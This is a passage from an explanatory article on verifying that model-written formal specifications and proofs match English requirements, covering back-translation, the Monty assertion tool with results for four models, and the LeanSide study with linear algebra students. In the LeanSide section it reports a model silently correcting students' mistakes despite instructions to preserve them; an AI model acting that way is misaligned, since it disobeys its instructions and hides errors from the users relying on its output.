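The second model can also miss a mismatch because English is ambiguous. If the requirement and the translation both state that a light stays on "until" another comes on, the model may confirm that they match even though only one of them allows the first light to stay on forever.

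Sometimes the fault lies outside the lemma. The tool's documentation includes this example for the requirement that a counter is never negative:

```dafny
lemma CounterNonNegative(m: int)
  requires Inv(m)
  ensures m >= 0
{}
```

`Inv` stands for the application's invariant, which is defined elsewhere. If no number could satisfy `Inv`, the lemma would be vacuous, but its English translation could look the same, so a reviewer would also have to check the definition.

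Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page describes a version for TypeScript functions. The developer writes a sentence beside each function's formal contract, and the tool checks whether the two agree and produces a report of the guarantees. This gives reviewers something readable next to the code, but they need to remember that the proof covers the contract, not the sentence.

### Comparing the meaning clause by clause

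In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) combine back-translation with tests and questions to the user. Their tool, Monty, turns an English sentence about a Java method into an assertion. In one example, the method inserts an element into a list, and the sentence requires the list to hold the new element at the chosen position afterwards if that position was valid.

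In a list of three elements, the valid positions for an insertion are 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the new element can go at the end. An assertion that covers only positions below the list's size misses position 3.

Monty has a model write five candidate assertions and runs each against automatically generated tests. It also has a model translate each assertion back into English and check whether every clause in the translation appears in the original sentence, and vice versa. The model scores the match from −1 to 1, and Monty rejects candidates that average below 0.6 over eight comparisons.

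Monty then keeps the best candidate that the code satisfies and also the best one that it violates, because the code might be wrong. If both remain, it finds a case where they differ, such as inserting an empty value, and asks the user which result is right.

The table shows how four models did on 96 tasks, with and without Monty:

| Model | Wrong on the first attempt | Wrong with Monty | No answer from Monty |
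|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-oss | 22 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 7 | 1 |

Monty makes wrong assertions less common, partly because it sometimes gives no answer. This is worthwhile if the user then writes the assertion or asks an expert. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.8, which made few mistakes without Monty.

The clause comparison was a weak signal by itself. Across all the candidates GPT-oss wrote, it scored 0.659 on a measure of how well it ranked correct assertions above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a model to compare the formula directly with the English scored 0.622. Back-translation therefore seems to help less here than claimcheck's results suggest, although the two evaluations used different kinds of specification.

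Monty also did poorly when the English described something that the code didn't do. On 66 deliberately wrong or misleading assertions, Qwen2.5-Coder's first attempt was right 11 times and Monty's final answer was right five times. Liu and colleagues think that models tend to write assertions that look valid. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding bugs, because a correct assertion should fail on faulty code.

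In the full evaluation of 541 tasks, software answered Monty's questions in place of real users, using the correct assertion. With GPT-oss, only 15 tasks produced a question with a correct assertion among the two choices. Claude wrote most of the English sentences from correct formulas, which probably made them clearer than a typical developer's comments.

### Students checking a translation of their own reasoning

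In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a translation interface with people. LeanSide checks proofs that students write in ordinary mathematical language. It translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and translates the result back into English. The model that writes this English receives the Lean code and any error message, but not the student's proof. Students can therefore compare LeanSide's interpretation with their intended meaning without learning Lean.

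The researchers used the system in a university linear algebra course and analysed sessions with 23 students. None knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof. The students and experts independently judged whether the translation of each step was faithful.

LeanSide was unfaithful to 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but to 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases it had silently repaired a small mistake. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the matrices might no longer have compatible sizes, and Lean would reject the statement. The model corrected the mistake so that Lean would accept the statement, although it was instructed to preserve mistakes. An agent that translates a flawed requirement could do the same, and the user would never learn that the original was wrong.

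The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones, which is encouraging, especially for people who couldn't read the formal version. But faithful translations were far more common, so if those percentages applied to all 1,155 steps, students would have flagged about 145 faithful translations along with about 33 of the 40 unfaithful ones. Missing a mistranslation is more serious than losing some time to a false alarm, because it can lead someone to rely on a proof of the wrong statement.

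Feedback about errors was harder to understand. Experts judged that only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps explained the mistake usefully, because Lean often failed on a detail much smaller than the step the student had written. Software users could have the same trouble if a failed proof produced an error about a helper lemma instead of the refund rule they had approved.

The conditions also favoured the students, who had just written the reasoning and explained it aloud when a researcher asked them whether each translation matched what they meant. A manager approving 40 translated requirements at the end of the day would probably be less careful. None of these experiments asked programmers to review a formal contract that a model had written from their own request, so LeanSide's results are only indirect evidence of how well programmers would do that.
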